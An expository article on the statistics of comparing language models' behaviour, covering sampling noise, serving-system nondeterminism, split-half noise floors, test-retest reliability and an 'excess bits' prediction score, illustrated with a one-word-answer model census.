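# Testing whether two AI models behave differently: excess bits, sampling noise and statistical power

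## What a behavioural comparison measures, and why one model's answers vary

A behavioural comparison of language models puts the same questions to two or more models and measures how far their answers differ. A developer may want one before replacing an old release. An auditor may want to check whether a company is serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises, and a safety team may want to know whether one model complies with harmful requests more often than another. All three comparisons are difficult because a language model often gives a different answer when asked the same question again, so two sets of answers would differ somewhat even if the same model had produced both.

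When asked to "Name a gemstone," model A might answer *diamond* and model B *sapphire*, but on a second run A might answer *ruby* and B *diamond*. Models differ greatly in how much their answers vary between runs. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 such prompts, eight times each, to a large panel of models that included two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model. The earlier version, v3-0324, gave the same answer all eight times on 35 prompts, while the later v3.2 did so on only 7. Their most frequent answers differed on 40 prompts. Some of these differences are presumably real changes, but some would probably also appear between two batches of answers from v3.2 alone, and the count of 40 doesn't show how many.

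An *item* is one fixed question or situation that researchers give every model. A *sample* is one answer drawn from a model on one item. A model's *behavioural profile* is the set of its answer probabilities across all the items. Researchers can't observe a profile directly, so they estimate it from samples.

Samples can make identical profiles look different and different profiles look identical. Suppose an item has two possible answers, yes and no, and A and B each answer yes with probability 0.5. One sample from A and one from B will disagree half the time, although the models are identical on this item. If B instead answers yes with probability 0.7, the two samples still disagree half the time (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5), so the rate of agreement between single answers cannot distinguish a real gap of 20 percentage points from no gap. Eight samples from each model are better, but still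 rough. Two models that both answer yes with probability 0.5 will produce the same number of yeses in only about 20% of comparisons, and their shares of yes will differ by 25 percentage points or more in about 45%.

The One-Word Census is a convenient running example because one-word answers are easy to compare exactly. It gave 105 models 95 prompts of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", on categories such as cheeses, deserts, virtues and car brands, plus one unconstrained prompt, "Pick a word." Each model received each prompt eight times, every time in a fresh conversation with no system prompt. Parikh requested a temperature of 1 throughout, though some hosts ignore this setting, which controls how evenly a model's random choices are spread. The calls went through OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to a company hosting the model. A script then reduced each reply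 to a single lower-case word, merged plurals and spelling variants, and matched answers exactly, without a second model acting as judge. This left 78,348 valid answers, most of them from September and early October 2026. Eight samples give a coarse view of any one item, because a model that gives some answer 10% of the time will never give it in 43% of such batches.

### Where the variation comes from

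The most familiar source of variation is the random choice of tokens, the words or pieces of words from which a model builds its text. At each step the model computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by dividing e^z for each token by the sum of e^z over all tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-service agent with four possible next tokens and scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking a question and 0.019 for denying the request. The software then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that interval contains the number. Two runs of this agent would take different actions about 53% of the time. Since the model computes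 each new set of scores from the text so far, including the tokens already chosen, one early difference can change the rest of the reply. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes this source of variation but changes the behaviour under study.

The choice of items matters as well, since another set of questions would have given another result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a large imaginary pool. He writes the score on question i as s_i = x_i + ε_i, where x_i is the model's mean score on that question and ε_i is the part that changes from run to run. With n questions and K samples of each, the variance of the average score is

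(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

where Var(x) is the spread of the mean scores across questions and E[σ²] is the average run-to-run variance. Extra samples shrink only the run-to-run term. In Miller's worked case, with right-or-wrong scoring and difficulty spread evenly, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Two samples per question instead of one then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds. He warns for the same reason against treating all the answers as independent. Each census model's 768 answers come from 96 prompts, and for a claim about one-word questions in general, 96 is the number that limits precision. For a claim about those 96 prompts and no others, Var(x) drops out, and more samples are enough.

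Small changes in wording can change a profile substantially. Across the census panel, "Name a gemstone" drew *diamond* in 30% of answers. When Parikh asked 44 models for "a precious stone" instead, *diamond* took 88%. The two panels differ, but hardly enough to explain that gap. Asking for a single word can also change the answers. The panel's most common painter is Picasso, with 59% of answers, when one word is required, but free replies most often name Vincent van Gogh first. An item is therefore an exact string of words, and a result for "gemstone" can't be applied to "precious stone" without a new measurement.

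The remaining source of variation is the serving system, the software and hardware that run the model. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a 2025 post by the company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. On a busy server, the order depends on the batch size, the number of requests processed together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the resulting differences in the last digits can change which token scores highest when two scores nearly tie. According to the Thinking Machines post, quoted by Willison (2025), this varying load is the main reason almost all commercial endpoints give inconsistent answers. In the company's test, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature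 zero produced 80 distinct completions. After its engineers rewrote the numerical routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 completions were identical.

Answers can vary for reasons other than server load. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes an experiment that sent requests one at a time. Answers could still change when the server reused stored computation from the beginning of an earlier prompt. With that reuse switched off, the runs matched token for token.

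*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured these disturbances by running the same prompts 50 times alongside other requests and recording the token probabilities. About 90% of the probabilities changed by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% changed by as much as 5%. The larger changes were in tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, which follows from how softmax turns scores into probabilities. With two candidate tokens, a small change in the score difference changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The variance of a sampled yes/no answer is also p(1 − p), so the items on which a model's answers already vary most are also the most sensitive to disturbances from the server.

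Repeating a run reveals random jitter of this kind, but not a constant difference between two serving systems. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), rerunning the model on the same backend (the program that executes the model) changed 0.86% of the texts, whereas switching to another backend changed about 52%. A researcher who had only repeated the run on one backend would have called the model almost deterministic.

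Differences in a model's text sometimes change its score. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five backends with a reference program, using greedy decoding and the same weights, prompts and hardware. One 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 78.47% on a set of school mathematics problems under the reference and 61.87% under a backend called Ollama. Much of that 16.6-point gap came from Ollama's default penalty on repeated words rather than from rounding, since switching off the penalty alone raised the score by 11.67 points. Ollama also added a beginning-of-text marker to the prompt. The same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to extract harmful answers varied by 8.9 points with the backend. A safety comparison between an old release on one backend and a new release on another could therefore show a change of that size even if the weights were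 identical.

These were open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on the researchers' own machine, so the figures may not hold for large commercial services. Outsiders cannot run the equivalent experiment on those services, but they can record what the provider discloses. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns of small differences over time in the responses to identical requests, and offers a "system fingerprint" field to help users track changes. Pape and colleagues advise anyone who uses a routing service to log the provider behind each request, and to treat the result as tied to its date if they can fix neither the route nor the model version. The census and most other studies of commercial models compare the models as served.

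### Testing one binary item

Suppose an old release has answered a yes/no item so many times that we know its probability of answering yes is 0.5. The new release has answered the same item eight times and said yes seven times. Has the behaviour changed?

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption of no difference, here that the new release also answers yes with probability 0.5. The *p-value* is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Eight yes/no answers can come in 256 equally likely sequences. Of these, 18 contain zero, one, seven or eight yeses, so the p-value for seven yeses is 18/256, or 0.07. Eight yeses would have given 2/256, or 0.008. A p-value of 0.07 does not mean a 7% chance that the releases are the same, because the calculation already assumes that they are. By convention, researchers report a difference when the p-value falls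 below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05, so seven yeses out of eight are not enough to report one.

A test's *false-positive rate* is how often it reports a difference when there is none. In this example, only zero or eight yeses pass the threshold, so the rate is 0.8%. This is well under the nominal 5% because with eight answers the rate can change only in large steps. A test's *power* is how often it reports a difference of a given size when that difference exists. If the new release answers yes with probability 0.7, a 20-point shift, the test detects the change with probability 0.7⁸ + 0.3⁸, which is just under 6%. It would miss even a shift to 0.9 more than half the time.

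With 100 samples, a result of 61 or more yeses, or 39 or fewer, counts as a change. The false-positive rate is about 3.5%, and the power against a true probability of 0.7 rises to about 98%. A real study usually has to estimate the old release's probability too, which adds noise and lowers the power. Eight samples on a single item can reveal only drastic changes, so a design like the census has to pool many items to detect smaller ones.

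### Surprisal and entropy

Pooling requires a common unit, and counts of yes don't work for items with dozens of possible answers. Information theory provides one, the bit. The *surprisal* of an answer is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability a predictor gave that answer before it occurred. If a predictor assigns 0.5 to each side of a fair coin, every toss has a surprisal of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the predictor assigns the correct probabilities, each head has a surprisal of 0.515 bits and each tail has a surprisal of 1.737 bits.

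*Entropy* is the average surprisal when the predictor's probabilities are the true ones. The fair coin's entropy is 1 bit. The 70/30 coin's is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.881 bits, and no predictor can average less than that over the long run. Similarly, part of any surprisal score for a model's answers comes from the target model's own randomness, and would remain even if the predictor's probabilities were the true ones.

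Parikh scores each census model by the average surprisal of its answers under the pooled answers of the other 104. The formula adds one to every answer's count so that a word no other model gave has a large but finite surprisal. Each additional bit means that the model's answers are, on average, half as likely under the rest of the panel. The answer *diamond* scores about 1.74 bits when 30% of the pool gives it and 0.18 bits when 88% does. But the score alone does not show why a model's answers are surprising. A model that names gouda every time, when the others say cheddar, can score the same as one that names half a dozen different cheeses.

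## How far one model differs from itself

The *noise floor* is the difference measured between two sets of answers from the same model. A difference between two models is weak evidence that they behave differently unless it exceeds that floor. For the two DeepSeek versions in the census, the floor would be the number of prompts on which the most common answer differs between two batches from v3.2 alone. Researchers can estimate the floor by randomly splitting a model's existing samples in half and comparing the halves.

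### Splitting the samples

The split-half procedure runs as follows:

1. On each item, shuffle the model's samples and deal them into two equal halves.
2. Compute the chosen measure between the halves. It must be the same measure that will later compare the two models.
3. Average the results over all items, which gives one number for this split.
4. Repeat with fresh shuffles, at least a few dozen times.
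5. Report the distribution of these numbers, for example the median and the 95th percentile.

A common measure for answers that have no numerical order is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. Let P and Q be the answer frequencies in the two halves, M their average, and H the entropy in bits. The divergence is

H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

It is 0 when the halves have identical frequencies and 1 bit when they have no answer in common.

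Suppose a model has answered a yes/no item eight times, with four yeses and four noes. There are 70 ways to split these answers into a first and a second half of four each. In 36 of them, each half gets two yeses, so the divergence between the halves is 0. In 32, one half gets three yeses and the other gets one, which gives 0.189 bits. In the remaining 2, one half gets all four yeses, and the divergence is 1 bit. The average over all 70 splits is 0.115 bits, although every answer came from the same model.

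Repeating the split keeps the result from depending on one particular shuffle, but it adds no information about the model. The eight samples for an item can be divided into equal halves in only 35 ways, and every split uses the same eight answers. An answer that the batch happens to miss is therefore missing from every split. Because fifty splits are not fifty independent experiments, the spread across them is only a rough guide to how much the result might change with a fresh batch.

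The same halves can be used for other measures. *Excess bits* scores how well one model predicts another, and its baseline is how well one half of a model's samples predicts the other half.

### Why small halves raise the floor

The fewer samples each half contains, the more the halves differ by chance. If a model answers yes with probability p, its share of yeses in n samples has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The gap between two such shares has twice that variance, so the typical gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The Jensen–Shannon divergence depends on the square of the gaps, so it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. For two sets of n samples from one model with k possible answers, it averages about (k − 1)/(4n ln 2) bits once n is reasonably large. With the same number of samples, this average is higher for items with more possible answers.

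If a model answers yes half the time, two sets of four samples from it differ by an average of 0.122 bits, by exact calculation. The average falls to 0.051 bits with eight samples in each set, and to about 0.004 bits with 100.

Splitting one model's eight samples in half gives a floor for sets of four, which is too high for comparing two models with eight samples each. Suppose model A says yes half the time and model B 75% of the time. Over many such items, eight samples from each will differ by 0.106 bits on average. That is below the 0.122 bits found between halves of four, so a real gap of 25 percentage points looks like noise. The correct floor, for sets of eight, is 0.051 bits, so the difference is about twice what chance would produce.

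Researchers can avoid the mismatch by comparing four random samples from A with four from B, over many draws. This is fair but discards half the data each time. If the budget allows, collecting sixteen samples from the reference model is better, because each half then contains eight.

The effect of size is easy to see in a large study of text corpora rather than models. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) sorted web documents by language and region and estimated how each group, or "locale", spreads over 14 cultural categories. They wanted to know whether locales, such as Egyptian and Moroccan web pages in Arabic, differ by more than the noise in their method. For each of 4,715 locales, they split the documents at random into two halves 50 times, and each time measured the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) between the category shares of the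 two halves.

| Documents sampled from the locale | Number of locales | Median distance between halves | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 1,047 | 0.00106 | 0.00282 |
| 2,000–5,000 | 1,106 | 0.00066 | 0.00182 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 650 | 0.00043 | 0.00116 |
| 10,000 (the maximum) | 1,912 | 0.00032 | 0.00087 |

The median falls by a factor of 3.3 from the smallest group to the largest. Under a square-root law, the factor would be between 2.2 and 3.2, so the fit is close but not exact. Each row contains different locales, which may differ in more than their number of documents.

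Pooling all sizes gave a 95th percentile of 0.0019. The Egyptian and Moroccan pages differ by 0.079, so the conclusion is the same whether we use the pooled floor or the one for their own size. The choice would matter for two locales of 10,000 documents each that differed by 0.001, because that distance is below the pooled floor but above the floor for that size.

### Splitting the items

Splitting the samples shows how much the answers would change if researchers asked the same questions again. To test whether a result would hold for different questions, researchers split the questions. The two halves then have no questions in common, so researchers can't compare them answer by answer. They need to give each model a summary score on each half, and they usually check whether the two halves rank the models in the same order.

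Parikh randomly divided the prompts into two halves 50 times and ranked the models by the census's surprisal scores on each half. The median rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.87, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

This figure understates the reliability of the full census, because each half contains only about 48 prompts. The *Spearman–Brown correction* estimates the correlation that two full-length tests would have:

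r_full = 2r / (1 + r)

With r = 0.87 this gives 1.74/1.87, or 0.93, the corrected value Parikh reports. The formula follows from treating each score as a stable part plus noise. If T is the variance of the stable parts across models and N is the variance of the noise in a half-length test, two half-length tests correlate at T/(T + N). Doubling the number of items halves the noise variance, so two full-length tests correlate at T/(T + N/2), which equals 2r/(1 + r). The derivation assumes that the halves are equally noisy and have independent errors. It applies to ordinary correlations, so using it for ranks is an approximation.

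Models with similar scores may swap places in the ranking even with a correlation of 0.93. The correlation grows with the range of scores on the panel, and the census scores run from 1.00 to 5.30 bits. Models far apart in that range will keep their order on almost any set of prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 both score 1.35, and Parikh warns that adjacent ranks have no meaningful order because their confidence intervals overlap so widely.

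Rewording questions is a milder change than replacing them. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes "sampling stability", which concerns variation between runs of one prompt, from "perturbation stability", which concerns variation between versions of the prompt that differ in seemingly irrelevant details. The contrast between "gemstone" and "precious stone" in the census suggests that a model can be stable across runs but not across versions.

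### The noise ceiling

Noise also limits how well any predictor of a model's behavior can score. A study might measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one, separately for questions on law, chemistry and other subjects. A predictor then guesses the rate for each subject, and the researchers correlate the guesses with the measurements. If each measured rate rests on 20 answers, it may easily be off by 10 percentage points. Even a perfect predictor, which guesses the true rates exactly, would then score a correlation below 1. That score is called the *noise ceiling*.

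If measured rates are true rates plus noise, two independent measurements correlate at T/(T + N), where T is now the variance of the true rates across subjects and N is the variance of the noise. This correlation is called the reliability. A perfect predictor has no noise, so its correlation with one measurement is the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.64, the maximum correlation is 0.8, and a predictor that correlates at 0.4 reaches half the maximum.

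In *Strangers to Themselves*, a study of whether models can predict their own behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) estimated reliability by simulating repeats of the study, because running them would be expensive. They used a *parametric bootstrap*, which generates artificial data from a formula instead of reusing recorded answers. For each subject, they drew as many random yes/no outcomes as there were recorded answers, using the measured rate as the probability. Doing this twice for every subject gives two sets of artificial measurements, and the correlation between the sets is one estimate of reliability. Blandfort and Pawar averaged this correlation over 300 such pairs and took the square root.

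They dropped a combination of model and test if its reliability was below 0.5 (a ceiling below about 0.71), where noise contributes more to the measured differences than real variation does. They also dropped combinations with constant rates or fewer than three usable conditions (here, subjects). These criteria removed 15 of 108 combinations. In nine of them the model had never shown the behaviour, so there was no order to predict. The other six had some variation, but too much of it could have been sampling error. The criteria use only measured behaviour, never the predictions, so they cannot favour one prediction method over another. Without them, a low correlation could mean either that a predictor is useless or that there was nothing measurable to predict.

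This kind of simulation somewhat overestimates reliability, because it treats the measured rates as the true ones when noise has already spread them further apart. If T and N are equal, the real reliability is 0.5, but the simulation gives about 0.67, and a ceiling of 0.82 instead of 0.71. Predictors then look a little worse than they are. The cut-off is also less strict than it sounds, because rates with no real differences between subjects would come out near 0.5 in the simulation, and some could pass.

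### Repeating the measurement on another day

Comparing two halves of a dataset cannot reveal anything the halves share. In the FineWeb-CLaR corpus, human annotators agreed with the automatic category labels on only 22% of the topics they checked, yet the distances between halves were tiny because both halves were labelled the same way. Samples collected from one model in one session also share the date, the model version, the exact prompt and usually the hosting company.

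*Test-retest reliability* is the agreement between complete repeats of a measurement, usually on separate occasions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) says that repeats of a prompt may differ because of random sampling, floating-point arithmetic and silent updates to the model. Two halves of a sample collected in one afternoon will reflect the first and some of the second, but rarely an update. The same paper says that retesting is still necessary at a temperature of 0, whereas *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) predicts near-perfect consistency at that setting. The Thinking Machines test at temperature 0 favours the view that retesting is still necessary.

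The census includes a check on changes over time. In July 2026, Parikh collected four runs from each of 44 models on the 31 prompts of an earlier version. He compared these with new answers from the 41 models still available in September and October. For each prompt, he pooled the answers of all 41 models and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the July and autumn pools, which averaged 0.031 bits. Two random halves of the same runs differed by 0.028 bits. The most common answer changed on 2 of the 31 prompts, from *sapphire* to *diamond* for gemstones and from *ant* to *butterfly* for insects.

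Parikh concludes that the panel's answers changed no more over three months than they would under resampling. The comparison is fair in sample size, since each side has about 164 answers per prompt and a random half of all eight runs presumably has the same number. The change in gemstones is also unremarkable, because *diamond* and *sapphire* are nearly tied across the full panel, with 30% and 27% of answers. But he reports only the average for the random halves, not their spread, so readers can't tell how often chance alone would produce 0.031.

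The check also covers the panel as a whole rather than any single model. That suits its purpose, because each model's surprisal depends on the other models' answers, so a shift in the pool could change a model's score even if that model stayed the same. But a change in one model would barely register. If two answers each made up half the pool and one of the 41 models switched completely from one to the other, the expected divergence would rise by about 0.0004 bits, far too little to notice beside a floor of 0.028. The public transcripts would allow a separate comparison for each model, but with four samples on each side the floor would be much higher.

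Daily testing doesn't necessarily show how much a model drifts. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on just over 100 everyday tasks, such as naming a bird in a photograph or decoding a cipher, running each model at most once a day between 17 and 31 August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% over the period and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, but Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 17 August and lower on 23 and 26 August. The researchers suggest that these changes in score may reflect models improving and degrading after release.

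Sampling noise could explain much of it. Under the assumptions of Miller's worked case, where the average run-to-run variance is 1/6, a score on 100 pass/fail tasks would typically move by about 4 points from run to run. Two models only 1 point apart would then change places often, even if neither had changed. Results on the real tasks may vary less than that, but one run a day is not enough to tell. Two runs on the same day would have given an estimate of the noise to compare with the differences between days.

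A model's behavior does sometimes change over time, and stability on one kind of item is weak evidence of stability on another. In a trial run in July, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues saw GPT-5.6 Sol's performance apparently drop within days, and OpenAI then announced that it had modified the model. They also cite an older study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. But *From Prompts to Constructs* cites work in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a personality questionnaire stayed stable for about four months, across two versions of the model.

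How much a model differs from itself can also depend on the interface. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared repeated runs through the API, which programs use, with repeated runs through the chat interface. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the thinking version of GPT-5.4 had a test-retest reliability of 95.9% through the API and 77.5% through the chat interface. For Claude Haiku the figures were 92.5% and 91.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. A noise floor measured through the API may therefore be too low for comparing chatbots.

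Answers from one conversation have even more in common than answers from one day. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) asked 11 models about their attitudes and then measured how they behaved. For honesty, attitudes and behaviour correlated at 0.67 within a session and at 0.53 across separate sessions. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the correlation disappeared across sessions. When the researchers pooled tasks of this kind, only 2 of the 11 models still showed a clearly positive correlation across sessions. The models' statements about themselves remained fairly consistent, so the link to behaviour seems to have come largely from the shared conversation. Each sample for a split-half floor should therefore come from a fresh conversation, as the census samples did.

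A retest can also mix several changes together. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave nine models 157 questions in two languages, five times under each of two prompt wordings. The five repeats show the ordinary variation between runs. But the researchers tested the two wordings in separate periods, so they warn against attributing a difference to the wording alone, since the models may also have changed.

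A better design collects at least two batches from each model on one day and two more on a later day, with the same prompts, settings and route. The difference between a model's two batches from the same day gives the floor for sampling noise. Comparing batches of the same size from different days shows how much time adds. Alternating requests between the two models within each session also makes changes in server load affect both about equally. If researchers measured the models on different days, they should compare the difference between models with the difference between one model's batches from different days, not with the difference between halves of a single session.

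## Excess bits: scoring one model as a prediction of another

Split halves also provide a baseline for measuring how well one model's behaviour predicts another's. The *target* is the model whose answers researchers score, and the *predictor* is the model whose profile they use to predict those answers. *Excess bits* is the mean surprisal of some of the target's answers under the predictor's profile, minus their mean surprisal under a profile estimated from the target's other answers. An excess of 1 bit means the answers are on average half as likely under the predictor's profile as under the target's own.

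### What the subtraction removes

Let p(a) be the target's true probability of giving answer a, and q(a) the probability that the predictor assigns to it. Over many answers, the predictor's mean surprisal approaches

−Σ p(a) log₂ q(a)

This quantity is the *cross-entropy*. Adding and subtracting log₂ p(a) inside the sum splits it into two parts:

−Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) + Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a)/q(a)]

The first part is the target's entropy, which is the same for every predictor. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the predictor from the target, written D(p‖q). It is the average number of extra bits needed when using q instead of p, and it is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise.

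A predictor that gives yes and no equal probability has a surprisal of 1 bit for every answer to a yes/no item, whatever the target does. If the target also says yes half the time, its entropy is 1 bit and the divergence is 0. If the target always says yes, its entropy is 0 and the divergence is 1 bit. Mean surprisal is the same for the perfect prediction and the very poor one, but subtracting the target's entropy distinguishes them.

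Weather forecasters have the same problem, because some places and seasons are easier to predict than others. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that comparing scores from different situations can confuse predictability with skill. Forecasters often use a *skill score*, which divides a forecast's improvement over a reference by the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery show that such ratios can reward a forecaster for stating probabilities she doesn't believe. Excess bits avoids this problem by subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the predictor.

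### Why surprisal is a suitable score

A *strictly proper* scoring rule gives its best expected score to the true probabilities and to nothing else. Some natural alternatives to surprisal are not strictly proper. Suppose a target answers yes 70% of the time, and we score predictors by the average probability they gave to the answers that occurred. The correct 70/30 prediction scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but a predictor that gives yes a probability of 1 scores 0.70. Counting how often the predictor's most probable answer occurs also fails, because a predictor scores 70% whether it gives yes a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

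Surprisal is strictly proper and depends only on the probability of the answer that occurred, which is convenient when a question has hundreds of possible answers. The main alternative for yes/no items is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Its counterpart to the Kullback–Leibler divergence is (p − q)², which is never infinite but gives little weight to rare answers. For example, a rise from 0.1% to 1% adds less than 0.0001.

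Gneiting and Raftery (2007), the journal version of the same work, treats scores as rewards, so higher is better. Most later work treats them as losses, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Surprisal is a loss, so a lower score means a better prediction.

No published source appears to use "excess bits" as a standard name. The closest established term is "excess score", which Dawid and Musio (2014) use in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* for a predictor's expected score minus the entropy. With surprisal as the score, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) calls the same quantity "excess predictive log loss" and measures it in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The similarly named "Excess Description Length", from *Excess Description Length of Learning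 Generalizable Predictors* by Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), measures how much predictive structure a model absorbs from its data during fine-tuning and doesn't compare two models' answers.

### Computing the score from samples

Researchers who have only samples don't know p, so they can't compute the target's entropy exactly. Excess bits uses the split-half score in its place:

1. On each item, shuffle the target's samples and deal them into a reference half and a held-out half, with n samples in each.
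2. List the k possible answers, and turn the reference half into probabilities with *add-one smoothing*: an answer that occurred c times gets (c + 1)/(n + k).
3. Compute the mean surprisal of the held-out answers under these probabilities. This is the target's split-half score on the item.
4. Draw n samples from the predictor, smooth them in the same way with the same list of answers, and score the same held-out answers.
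5. Subtract the split-half score from the predictor's score.
6. Swap the two halves and repeat, then average over items and over many fresh shuffles.

Suppose a target answers yes 70% of the time and each half has five samples. The reference half can contain anywhere from zero to five yeses.

| Yeses in the reference half | Chance | Smoothed probability of yes | Expected surprisal of a held-out answer, in bits |
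|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1/7 | 2.032 |
| 1 | 2.8% | 2/7 | 1.411 |
| 2 | 13.2% | 3/7 | 1.098 |
| 3 | 30.9% | 4/7 | 0.932 |
| 4 | 36.0% | 5/7 | 0.882 |
| 5 | 16.8% | 6/7 | 0.998 |

Weighting the last column by the chances gives an expected split-half score of 0.963 bits. The target's entropy is 0.881 bits, so estimating its profile from five answers adds 0.082 bits.

The next table compares several predictors with this baseline. A "known" predictor has exact probabilities, perhaps because it is a stated forecast or because researchers have sampled it thousands of times. The "estimated" predictors are models with five samples each.

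| Predictor | Mean surprisal | Excess bits | True divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known 50/50 | 1.000 | 0.037 | 0.119 |
| Known 60/40 | 0.912 | −0.051 | 0.031 |
| 50/50, estimated from five samples | 1.087 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| 60/40, estimated from five samples | 1.010 | 0.047 | 0.031 |

The known 50/50 predictor appears much closer to the target than it is. The known 60/40 predictor even has a negative excess, although its probabilities are wrong. Its excess is negative because it is compared with a poor estimate of the target's profile, made from five answers. No predictor can have a lower expected surprisal than the target's true probabilities.

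Estimating the 50/50 model from five samples adds 0.087 bits, which almost cancels the 0.082 bits in the baseline. The predictor and the target's reference half should therefore have the same number of samples. Then, if the predictor is the same model as the target, the two amounts are equal and the expected excess is exactly zero.

For different models, the cancellation is only approximate. A model that says yes 80% of the time has a true divergence of 0.041 bits, but its expected excess is −0.018 when researchers estimate its profile from five samples. Smoothing pulls estimates from small samples towards equal probabilities, so the target's average estimate is 0.643 instead of 0.7. The 80/20 model's average estimate is 0.714, which is closer to 0.7. So even with matched samples, a negative excess doesn't show that two models are the same.

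Larger samples reduce these errors. With 50 samples in each half, the error from estimating the target falls from 0.082 to about 0.014 bits. The known 50/50 predictor then has an excess of 0.105 bits, the known 60/40 predictor 0.017, and the 80/20 model, also with 50 samples, about 0.035. All three are positive but still somewhat below the true divergences. These figures are long-run averages, and results from any single study will vary around them. A separate significance test is therefore needed to judge whether an observed excess is larger than chance would produce.

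### Smoothing and unseen answers

In the worked example, all five answers in the reference half are yes 17% of the time. Without smoothing, a single no in the held-out half would then have zero probability and infinite surprisal. Smoothing makes the surprisal finite, but its value depends on the researcher's choices.

The length of the answer list is one of these choices. If a model says *oak* all four times in its reference half, the smoothed probability of *oak* is 5/6 with two possible answers and 5/24 with twenty. Its split-half score is therefore 0.26 bits or 2.26 bits, although the model never varies. But if the target and the predictor have the same number of samples and the same answer list, the denominators cancel. The excess on one held-out answer is then

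log₂ [(c_target + 1)/(c_predictor + 1)]

where the two counts show how often the answer occurred in the target's reference half and in the predictor's samples. The length of the list no longer matters. This is useful for questions such as "Name a tree", where nobody knows how many answers a model might give.

The formula also limits how high the score can go for a given number of samples. If the target always says *oak* and the predictor always says *maple*, the true divergence is infinite, but four samples from each give an excess of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. With 50 samples from each, the excess is log₂ 51, or 5.67 bits. Excess bits from studies with different sample sizes are therefore not directly comparable, and when the models are very different, the score may mostly reflect the number of samples.

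Adding a constant other than one to each count changes the result too. With four samples each, the excess for *oak* against *maple* is 5.36 bits with a constant of 0.1, 3.17 with 0.5 and 1.58 with 2. But in the One-Word Census, Parikh found that these same constants barely changed the ranking of models, with rank correlations of at least 0.998. His predictor is a pool of roughly 800 answers per question, so a small addition to each count has little effect. A study with small samples should fix the constant in advance, and report how many held-out answers are missing from the target's reference half and how many from the predictor's samples.

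### The bias in an entropy estimated from few samples

Researchers might prefer to skip the splitting and compute the target's entropy directly from its observed answer frequencies. This *plug-in* estimate is too low on average, because it fits the probabilities to the same answers that it then scores. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, gives the approximate size of the bias when samples greatly outnumber possible answers. In bits, the estimate falls short by about

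(k − 1)/(2n ln 2)

for k possible answers and n samples. The shortfall is exactly the average divergence between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities.

For the 70/30 target with five samples, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.144 bits. The entropy estimate actually averages 0.709 bits, which is 0.173 below the true entropy of 0.881. If researchers subtracted this estimate instead of the split-half score, even a perfect predictor would appear to have an excess of 0.173 bits. The split-half score is too high, because it includes the extra bits that come from estimating a profile and then applying it to new answers. For large samples, those extra bits also approach (k − 1)/(2n ln 2), but at n = 5 smoothing reduces them to 0.082. Adding the formula's 0.144 to the excess of a known predictor would therefore overcorrect.

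The *Miller–Madow correction*, a standard fix for the plug-in estimate, adds the amount given by the formula, using the number of observed answers in place of k. In this example it raises the average estimate from 0.709 to 0.828, which removes about two thirds of the error.

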